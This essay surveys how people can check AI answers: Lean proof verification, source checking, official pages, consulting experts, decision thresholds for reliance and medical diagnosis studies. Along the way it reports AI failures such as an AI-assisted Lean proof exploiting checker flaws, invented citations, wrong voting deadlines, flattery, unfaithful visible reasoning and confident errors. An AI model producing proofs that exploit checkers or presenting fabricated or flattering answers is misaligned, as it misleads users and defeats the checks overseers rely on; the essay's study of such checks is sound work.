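The strongest check is a proof verified by computer, but it is available for very few of the questions people ask. A mathematical proof is a chain of steps that starts from a few accepted assumptions. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write out a proof so fully that a computer can check every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. Whether a proof passes doesn't depend on how persuasive it sounds or who wrote it.

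On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anybody to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

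The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the flaw. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel, and running several checkers makes a false pass much less likely because they are unlikely to share a bug. But Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both the flaw in Lean and an unrelated flaw in a separate checker.

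#### What the proof is a proof of

A successful check guarantees that the proof establishes the *formal statement*, the theorem as someone has written it in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended theorem, just as someone checking a sudoku has to compare the solution with the printed digits.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistranslation that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

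The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, warn that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". The maintainers of Lean's main library have checked its versions of several famous statements. For any other theorem, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. They also tell users to confirm that the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms, because an author can add a false axiom or use a command that skips part of the proof.

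Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. Xena estimates that the definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and reports not having met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the important ones.

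#### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing a broad range of results by an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

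About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count, and the three withdrawn ones did not. This is only weak evidence that machine checking catches such errors, because a single error led to all three withdrawals and most of the papers had no Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about the unchecked ones, some of which he thinks contain errors.

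A reader also can't assume that the code covers a paper's main claim. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary in the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

The code may also differ from the written argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code don't match. At one point, for example, the paper states a stronger estimate than the code proves. Anders Hansen, who led a study of this mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does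 not add up*. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader can therefore rely on the theorem, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

Most people will never run a computer check of a proof themselves. Anthropic asked Xena's author, whose computer ran out of memory, to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. A layperson has to take someone's word that the code passed. But others can repeat the test, so this requires much less trust than taking an expert's word that a long argument looks right.

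The patient can't use Lean to find out whether the supplement is safe. Someone could write pharmacology into Lean as axioms, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as those axioms.

### Running the result

Users can test many everyday answers by trying them out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that calculates the length of a shift. They can enter a few shifts whose lengths they already know. A formula that only subtracts the start time from the finish time gives the right answer for nine to five but the wrong one for ten at night to six in the morning.

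Passing a few ordinary tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If a formula is wrong in 10% of cases, it will pass five randomly chosen tests 59% of the time. Students in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong programs that had passed a few tests like these. Users will usually learn more by testing an unusual case, such as the night shift, than by testing another ordinary one.

Users should also work out the expected results themselves. If the chatbot writes both the formula and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both.

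Trying out an answer is a good check only when failure is visible and does little harm. Pressing a boiler's reset button as the manual describes is a reasonable test, but opening the gas valve is not. A patient could test an answer about a supplement only by taking it, and even then might learn nothing.

### Opening the source

If a chatbot cites a source, the user can open it, which takes a minute or two and often needs no expertise. People seldom do this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of less than 1% for the share of Google users who click through from an AI summary to check it against the source.

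A non-expert can first check whether the cited source exists. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, which reports the audit, also mentions an editorial by three editors of an education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. The editors could have found these errors with a search engine, so professionals skip this check too.

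The user then has to check whether the source supports the claim and whether it has been retracted. Even a real, relevant paper may have been. According to a report reposted on beSpacific, Weikuan Gu's team asked GPT-4o, an older model, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A reader who opened a retracted paper would normally see the retraction notice.

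Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch errors in AI answers when they have the source in front of them. They showed each of 162 members of the public 15 AI answers to questions about three popular articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI model's explanation instead of the article.

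| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Irons and colleagues report the first three rows. The estimates are calculated from those rows, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people who read all or part of the source caught roughly three quarters or more of the errors, compared with about 40% for those who read an explanation.

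These rates are much better than the one in ten assumed for the novice in the earlier example, and the participants weren't experts in animal conservation. However, each answer was in the article, which was written for the public. A patient who opens a clinical trial report may see that it names the supplement but be unable to tell whether the results apply to their dose and kidney function.

The paragraphs a search tool selects can also omit important information. Among people checking answers that summarised several points, those who had the whole article were somewhat more accurate than those who had three selected paragraphs, though the difference was not significant. They were significantly more accurate than those who had an AI explanation.

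Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, studied the same problem in a chatbot that draws on a food-science database. When asked why spinach is good for gout, the system in one run looked up gout but did not recognise spinach as a food to search for. The only sign of this was that spinach was missing from a table beside the answer. Everything in the table could be accurate, and the user would still have to notice the gap. In a study of six food-science researchers, Lee and colleagues concluded that users cannot verify a fact that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

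### Official pages

Some questions have answers that an institution decides. For example, the law sets the voter registration deadline, and the election office publishes it. A voter needs no expertise to check the deadline on the office's page, which is a much more direct source than a news article.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) shows why this check is worth making. Before the U.S. midterm elections in November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven widely used chatbots with questions that real voters ask. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

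On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used an interface meant for developers. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

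NPR saw one exchange in which Claude told a Michigan voter that the deadlines for registering online and by mail were later than they really were. Deadlines that were too early would have done little harm, since the voter would just have registered early. It makes sense to check a chatbot's dates most carefully when they would allow a delay.

Users should find the official page themselves, starting from a site they already know. NPR reports that political campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat, so a link in a chatbot's answer may lead to one of those pages. Official pages can be out of date or apply to another state, but a reader can usually see the date and the name of the office.

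The patient's nearest equivalent is the leaflet in the medicine's box. If the leaflet warns against the supplement by name, the patient should not take it without asking someone. If the leaflet doesn't mention the supplement, the patient has learned much less, because no leaflet can list every product on sale.

### Splitting an answer into parts

A user who can't check a whole answer may be able to check some of it. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about taking a supplement with a medicine can compare its description of the medicine with the label on the box, and its list of the supplement's ingredients with the bottle. The medicine's leaflet may confirm that bruising is a warning sign. But the patient can't test the chatbot's claim that the combination is "generally fine at normal doses".

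Confirming some of an answer's claims can tempt a user to trust the rest, even when the checks give no evidence about them. Suppose an answer makes five claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors in the claims are independent. The chance that all five are right is about 77%. If the user confirms four, the chance that the whole answer is right rises to 95%, but the fifth claim is no more likely to be right than before.

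Errors in a real answer are probably connected, so confirming four claims should make the fifth slightly more credible. But the claims a patient can check are mostly printed on labels and leaflets, and a model is least likely to get those wrong. Finding an error in one of them is more informative than confirming it. If the chatbot is wrong about what the medicine is for, the patient has good reason to distrust its advice about combining the medicine with anything else.

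Users can save effort by first checking the claim their decision depends on. For the patient, that is the claim about safety rather than the one about ingredients. Splitting an answer into claims won't reveal omissions, such as a warning the chatbot never gave.

### Asking an expert a narrower question

The patient can take the remaining claim to a pharmacist. A pharmacist can answer a question such as "Is this supplement safe with this blood thinner at this dose?" much faster than they can review four paragraphs of chatbot text, and is more likely to give a definite answer over the phone. Experts in the proof assistant Lean do something similar when they confirm that a formal statement matches what its author meant and let the computer check the millions of lines of proof.

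A question can also be too narrow. If the chatbot's answer left out the patient's third medicine, a question based on that answer will probably leave it out too. The patient should list everything they take and ask the pharmacist whether anything else matters. This is the only one of these checks likely to reveal an omission, because a pharmacist knows what people tend to leave out.

A patient who checks a chatbot's answer with a pharmacist would probably do better to ask the question before mentioning what the chatbot said. In an early test with five students, Lee and colleagues saw people anchor on the chatbot's answer, so they designed their system to show the evidence first. A busy pharmacist who hears "The chatbot says it's fine, is that right?" might anchor on that answer too. If the pharmacist's answer differs from the chatbot's, the patient can mention the chatbot's reasons and ask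 what is wrong with them.

### Explanations, visible reasoning and stated confidence

The checks people find easiest use only what is already in the chat window. They are weak because they depend on the model that gave the answer, and a wrong answer can pass them as easily as a right one.

Explanations have done less than researchers hoped to help people decide when to rely on AI. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2024 paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that this is because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. This is consistent with the study by Zhu and colleagues, in which undergraduates judged maths answers no better with justifications than without them.

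In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, some participants saw AI explanations that gave them a reason to agree with an answer, but not the article they could have checked it against. They rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among participants who had the whole article. The instructions may have contributed, because they said the explanation came from a different AI that would check the answer, when the researchers had actually asked the model to justify whatever answer it received. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, so explanations that always defended the answer might have misled people even more.

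One advantage of explanations was that people who read them rejected very few right answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those with explanations would have judged about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for those with the whole article. But the group with explanations would also have accepted about twice as many of the errors. That might be a good trade-off for questions about capercaillie, a threatened grouse in one of the articles, but it is a bad one for questions about blood thinners.

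Many chatbots also display some of their *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that users may mistake this text for an account of how the model reached its answer. Earlier studies found that the text does not always reflect that process. Users also often see a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing", instead of the text itself.

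Their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. They argue that visible reasoning makes a chatbot seem like something that can think, but people defer to it only if they also believe that it thinks better than they do.

An explanation can contain something to check, so Lack and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for their reasons. If the chatbot's reason is that the supplement contains no vitamin K, which can weaken some blood thinners, the patient can read the label. If the label lists vitamin K, the patient has evidence against the reason that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If it doesn't, the patient has confirmed one fact but still doesn't know whether some other ingredient matters.

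A chatbot's stated confidence gives the user nothing to look up. In the Marketplace article, David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, recommends giving the chatbot a standing instruction to report what it thinks is true and not what the user wants to hear. This may reduce flattery, but a model can't report an error that it hasn't detected. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. When a chatbot admits doubt, the user has good reason to ring the pharmacist, but a confident tone doesn't make the call unnecessary.

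## When declining to rely is the better choice

On a Sunday night the patient may have no pharmacist to ring. The chatbot has answered that the supplement is generally fine, and the medicine's leaflet doesn't mention the supplement. Besides believing the chatbot's answer, the patient can disbelieve it, suspend judgement, act on it without believing it, or use it only as a lead.

Disbelieving the answer means concluding that the capsule is dangerous, which is rarely justified. If the chatbot gets nine in ten such questions right, a patient who treats every yes as a no will be wrong nine times in ten. Poor reliability is a reason to ignore a source, but it supports the opposite of what the source said only if the source is wrong more often than right.

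Suspending judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving that the capsule is safe, fits the patient's evidence better. But it doesn't settle whether to take it, because by bedtime the patient will either have swallowed the capsule or not.

In 1992, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen distinguished between believing something and accepting it. As Dellsén explains in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, to *believe* something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to *accept* it is to have a policy of treating it as given in a particular context, as a premise for deciding what to do or think. People can choose what to accept much more easily than what to believe, and they can accept something in one setting and not in another. In Dellsén's example, a patient asks a doctor for a second opinion. The doctor sets aside her colleague's diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and test results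 suggest to her, whatever she believes all things considered.

Declining to rely on an answer is mostly a decision about what to accept, and a user can make it without first changing what they feel. The patient may be unable to stop feeling that the chatbot is right, because a fluent answer is hard to disregard, but they can still decide to treat the capsule as unsafe until the pharmacy opens. Conversely, a driver looking for a hospital in a strange town might defer to a chatbot's directions because there is nothing else to go on, even while thinking them no better than a coin toss.

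A lead needs much less support than a belief because people look into it before acting on it, though it is of little use to someone who can't follow it up. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a model that scanned a patient's medical records and flagged a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause of the illness. The model was right, but its suggestion would have been worth following up even with a one in ten chance of being correct, if a cheap test could confirm it. The patient at home can likewise treat a chatbot's answer as a lead by asking the pharmacist about any ingredient it mentions.

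### Clifford and James

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which Satta quotes in *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, the British mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford told the story of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. The owner had doubts about the ship, but he talked himself out of them by reflecting that it had survived many voyages and storms, and that Providence would protect the families on board. He collected the insurance when it sank.

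Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths, although the owner sincerely believed the ship was seaworthy. He argued that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to that belief. Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

A chatbot user who thinks "it has been right every time so far" is reasoning rather like the shipowner. Past voyages are some evidence, but they don't show that an old hull will survive the next one. The user is less to blame, though, because the shipowner had specific reasons for doubt and suppressed them.

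One objection is that the owner's mistake was sending the ship, whatever he believed. Clifford partly agreed, because a man who is certain that his ship is sound can still think it his duty to have it examined. Cohen drew the same distinction more than a century later. But Clifford thought this wasn't enough, because someone who already holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, cannot investigate it fairly. For example, a patient who has made up their mind about the capsule is likely to ask the pharmacist a leading question, such as "It's fine, isn't it?"

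Another objection is that people can't choose their beliefs, so nobody can have a duty about them. Satta describes the usual reply, which is that people control their beliefs indirectly, by choosing which evidence to attend to and whose testimony to seek. Chatbot users have enough indirect control to have such a duty, because they can at least decide whether to look anything up.

Clifford denied that his principle led to general scepticism. He saw that no one person can test a hundredth part of what humanity knows, and he did not want people to give up the rest. His principle is therefore compatible with Hardwig's view that relying on experts can be rational. However, it leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Satta reads "sufficient" as enough for a particular purpose, which suggests that the amount depends on what the belief is for. In a later defence, *The Cliffordian Virtue*, Zamulinski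 argues that being disposed to try to follow Clifford's rule is a virtue, and that its value lies more in trying than in succeeding. This milder version suits people who cannot measure how good their evidence is.

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), replied that people want to find the truth as well as avoid error. He was mainly defending religious faith. In a passage reproduced in Broadview Press' *The True and the Useful* (2011), he objected that telling people to wait for sufficient evidence puts the fear of error above the hope of truth. He argued that this advice is itself partly driven by passion, calling it "only intellect with one passion laying down its law."

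James limited his argument to choices between two beliefs that meet three conditions. Both beliefs must be *live*, meaning that they seem like real possibilities to the person choosing. The choice must be *forced*, or unavoidable, and *momentous*, which rules out small stakes and reversible decisions. When such a choice cannot, by its nature, be settled by the intellect, James held, people may and must let their feelings settle it, because leaving the question open carries "the same risk of losing the truth."

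The supplement question does not meet James's conditions, so the patient cannot use his argument to justify believing the chatbot out of hope. The patient can suspend judgement instead of choosing between "it is safe" and "it is dangerous". They do have to either take the capsule tonight or skip it, but skipping it is easy to reverse, since they can take it on Tuesday. A pharmacist can also settle the question on the evidence.

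James's point that people lose something by missing a true belief does apply to AI answers. A rule for relying on them has to count that loss as well as the harm a false belief can do, which is the subject of Clifford's story. In his preface, James wrote that no scientific method lets people steer safely between the dangers of "believing too little or of believing too much."

### A threshold for relying

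Suppose that relying on an answer gains B if the answer is right and loses L if it is wrong. The user's best alternative, which might be doing nothing, waiting or asking somebody else, is worth V in the same units. If p is the probability that the answer is right, relying is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)L

Relying is the better choice when this is greater than V. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + L) > L + V, so the user should rely only if

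p > (L + V) / (B + L)

Let B = 1 be the patient's gain from taking a supplement that is safe, and let L = 20 be the average harm from taking one that isn't. The harm is averaged because many people who take a risky combination will be fine and a few will bleed badly. The threshold for relying on the answer depends on what the patient could do instead.

| Best alternative | V | Rely only if p is above |
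|---|---|---|
| Go without, at no cost | 0 | 95% |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.5 | 98% |
| Do nothing, which is itself harmful | −3 | 81% |

Asking the pharmacist is worth 0.5 here because the patient will probably still get most of the benefit, less some delay and trouble. A good alternative raises the confidence needed to rely on the chatbot, so a patient who is 97% sure of its answer should take the capsule if nobody is available to ask, but should ring the pharmacist if they can.

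The last row fits someone far from any help who has missed a dose of the blood thinner itself and asks whether to take it late. It doesn't fit the supplement, which the patient can do without. If the person who missed the dose is 85% sure of the answer, relying on it is worth 0.85 − 3 = −2.15 on average, which is bad but better than the −3 for declining.

The threshold falls quickly when the stakes are lower. If a wrong answer about a boiler noise does only as much harm as a right one does good, and ignoring the noise does no harm, the answer is worth relying on when it is more than 50% likely to be right. So a chatbot that is equally accurate on both subjects can be accurate enough to rely on for the boiler but not for the capsule.

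The rule also requires much weaker evidence for following a chatbot's warning about an optional supplement than for following its reassurance. The patient needs to be more than 95% sure that the capsule is safe before taking it, so a 5% chance that it is dangerous is enough reason to leave it alone. This difference doesn't apply to the missed dose, where both taking it and skipping it can do harm.

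L has to include harm to other people. Clifford's shipowner collected his insurance money after the disaster, so counting only his own losses would have justified sending the ship.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the patient means to rely on the answer but could first make a check. The check costs c in time, money or trouble. It catches a share d of wrong answers and, for now, never rejects a right one. Whenever it catches an error, the patient falls back on the alternative and gets V instead of losing L, which is an improvement of L + V. The chance of this is (1 − p)d, so the check pays when

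(1 − p)d(L + V) > c

If the patient is 97% sure, has nobody to ask, and knows of a check that catches half of all errors, the check is worth 0.03 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.3, or about a third of the supplement's value to them. They should do the check unless the trouble of doing it outweighs that. For the boiler, where L is 1, the same check is worth 0.015, and most people would reasonably skip it.

Real checks also reject some right answers. If a check rejects a share f of them, the user loses B − V each time, which reduces the check's value by p × f × (B − V). Suppose asking "Are you sure?" makes a chatbot withdraw 30% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. For the patient who is 97% sure, catching wrong answers adds 0.18 and losing right ones subtracts 0.19, so acting on the reply would leave the patient very slightly worse off, even though asking takes no effort.

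The formula assumes that the user would otherwise have relied on the answer. A patient who is only 90% sure should leave the capsule alone, so a check can't save them from taking it. It can only make them sure enough to take it. If it catches half the errors, an answer that passes is about 94.7% likely to be right, which is still just under the threshold, and the check was a waste of time. If it catches 80%, a pass raises the probability to about 98%. On average that check is worth

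p(B − V) − (1 − p)(1 − d)(L + V) = 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.5

A given check is most useful to a user whose confidence is right at the threshold for relying on the answer, because it is most likely to change their decision. It helps less if they are already nearly certain or would need much more evidence.

### When nobody knows the probability

The weakest part of this reasoning is the estimate of p, because a model's average accuracy may be very different from its accuracy on this patient's question, as in the earlier example of routine and unusual questions.

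The averages also differ widely between models. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that, working alone on the same hard medical cases, GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.4%. General test scores are also only a rough guide to safety. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises a test of 31 models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing benchmarks.

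A user who can't give an exact figure may still be able to give a range, such as 90% to 99%. If the whole range is above the threshold, the user can rely on the answer. This is true for the person with the missed dose, whose threshold was 81%. If the whole range is below the threshold, the user should decline.

For the capsule, the 95% threshold falls inside the range. Relying is worth −1.1 on average if p is 90% and 0.79 if p is 99%, while going without is worth 0. The largest possible regret is therefore 1.1 for relying and 0.79 for declining, which slightly favours declining. If a pharmacist is available, the regrets are 1.6 for relying and 0.29 for declining, which clearly favours declining. Someone who treats every figure in the range as equally likely can use the midpoint, 94.5%, which is just below the threshold and so also favours declining.

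When the range for p includes the threshold, the patient also has good reason to look for a way to check the answer, since a check is most useful then. The patient has almost no way to refine the estimate of p, so it makes little sense to spend an hour trying.

The patient may not know L either, because it depends partly on how likely and how severe a bleed would be. The threshold rule doesn't account for dangers the user hasn't thought of, so someone who has never heard that supplements can affect blood thinners may set L near zero and conclude that almost any answer will do.

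### The case against refusing

The same rule yields a powerful argument for relying on AI. Suppose the only alternative to the chatbot is another adviser, who is right with probability q and whose mistakes are just as harmful. Then V = qB − (1 − q)L. Putting this into the threshold gives

(L + qB − (1 − q)L) / (B + L) = q

B and L have cancelled out, so the user should follow whichever adviser is right more often, however dangerous a mistake would be. High stakes are a reason to avoid relying on anyone if possible, and otherwise to find the best adviser, but not to prefer a human who is less accurate than the AI.

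In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed cases much more accurately than doctors. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the doctors could use textbooks and the internet on the hard cases.

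*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the method. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

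In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated the antibiotics as the likely cause of the illness, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

Evidence from actual emergency patients is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes a study that Michigan Public reported, in which OpenAI's o1 gave a second opinion on 76 cases. Its diagnosis was exactly or nearly right in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for physicians.

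People can lose the advantage of a better system by overriding it. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses where the AI alone outperformed the people alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes three trials that compare doctors alone, doctors with an AI model, and the model alone.

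| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Deciding how to manage five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing ten possible diagnoses for hard cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The AI helped the doctors in all three trials, but in the first they gained only two of the eighteen points they would have gained by copying its answers. In the second they gained nearly all the points that copying would have given them. The scores don't show how much of the shortfall came from doctors rejecting good advice and how much came from asking for it poorly. The models were much weaker than current ones, so doctors who overrode a current model as freely would probably lose more.

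Finally, there may be no other adviser. Nori and colleagues expect clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places to benefit most, and many patients have no clinician at all. If those patients refuse an AI answer, they have only their own guess, and V can be well below zero.

### Which of these points apply to a chatbot at home

The Microsoft result still matters for a patient who has an ordinary chatbot rather than MAI-DxO, because most of the performance came from a general model that anyone can use. According to UA.News, GPT-5 with a short prompt came within about four percentage points of the full system on the hard cases, and the full system brought no significant improvement on the emergency ones.

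A stronger objection is that the model had more information than a person at home can usually give it. GPT-5's requests would have cost an estimated $8,400 per case, mostly for tests, and a person at home can't order a scan or a biopsy. The gatekeeper also answered every specific question accurately and in clinical language, while members of the public often leave something out, as they did in Bean and colleagues' trial. So the 83% is not an estimate of p for someone typing symptoms into a phone.

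The mix of cases was unusual too. Nori and colleagues note that none of the journal cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache have nothing seriously wrong with them. The study doesn't show whether a system that excels at rare diseases would alarm many of these people or do very well on their complaints, which are easier to diagnose.

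Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the study scored only diagnoses, not the safety of treatment or what happened to patients afterwards. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the diagnosis on file in 13 of them, so the diagnoses treated as correct were sometimes wrong. The patient with the capsule is asking about a treatment, and a high score for naming diseases is only indirect evidence of accuracy on drug interactions.

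The doctors were generalists working alone. In practice they would refer many of these cases to specialists, whom the study did not test. The finding that stakes cancel out applies only when the user must choose between two advisers, but a doctor can also admit to not knowing and send the patient to someone who does. A pharmacist asked about a common blood thinner is also answering a routine question in their own field, unlike a family doctor faced with one of the journal's hardest puzzles. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 36% about how often the pharmacist would be right.

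The evidence on overrides applies to some lay users. A patient who reads that a headache needs urgent care, decides that the chatbot is exaggerating and goes to bed has replaced a better-informed answer with a hunch. The trials are evidence against doing this, and for systems with a proven record they give some support to preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. But a patient who holds off taking a capsule and rings the pharmacist on Monday has suspended judgement and gone to a better source rather than overridden the chatbot, and the trials did not test that.

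The next study may provide direct evidence about patients. UA.News reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will let consenting patients use the system alongside their usual treatment and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

The argument that people may otherwise have no answer applies more strongly to lay users than to doctors, who can fall back on their training. For lay users, it is strongest when they have no other source and waiting would do harm. A person who has missed doses of a blood thinner and can't reach anyone has good reason to act on an answer that is probably right. Someone asking about an optional supplement loses very little by waiting a few days to check.

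## Rules for declining to rely on an answer

Few people will work out a probability threshold before asking a chatbot about a capsule. They need a rule they can remember, and judges, librarians, conference organisers and bloggers have written several. Lange's four conditions are for deciding when to stop deferring to a system that has already proved reliable. These other rules cover the more common case, in which nobody has tested the chatbot on the user's kind of question. The user checks something easier to observe than the chatbot's accuracy, such as whether they could recognise a mistake or whether anyone takes responsibility for the text.

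### What the user can verify

Judges in England and Wales may use AI to find material that they would recognise as correct but don't have to hand. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) calls AI a poor way to find "new information you cannot verify". For example, a judge who remembers a leading case on leaking roofs but not its name can ask a chatbot for the name, but one who knows nothing about marine salvage should not use a chatbot to learn the law on it.

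The judiciary added a position statement in October 2026. It accompanies the 2025 guidance, which remains the latest version (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI*, 2026). The statement requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). The rule suits users like Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. When he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, he said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one.

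Recognition is a weak test by itself, because feeling familiar with a topic can make a wrong answer more convincing, as Yazan and colleagues' results suggest. The guidance for judges also requires them to check the final text against an authoritative legal source, and this check probably prevents more errors than recognition does.

The rule must also apply to everyone who works for the judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and contained invented passages of legislation. The court explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the record. An appeals court removed the judge from the case in October.

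Laypeople may be able to verify some correct answers on a subject they don't know, even though they would recognise few on sight. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) shows how easy it is to overlook this. The judges' guidance warns that public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people. An AI expert sent the blog's author a reply from Claude saying that this was wrong and that the major companies do not train on users' conversations by default. The author saw no way to check Claude's reply without asking another chatbot.

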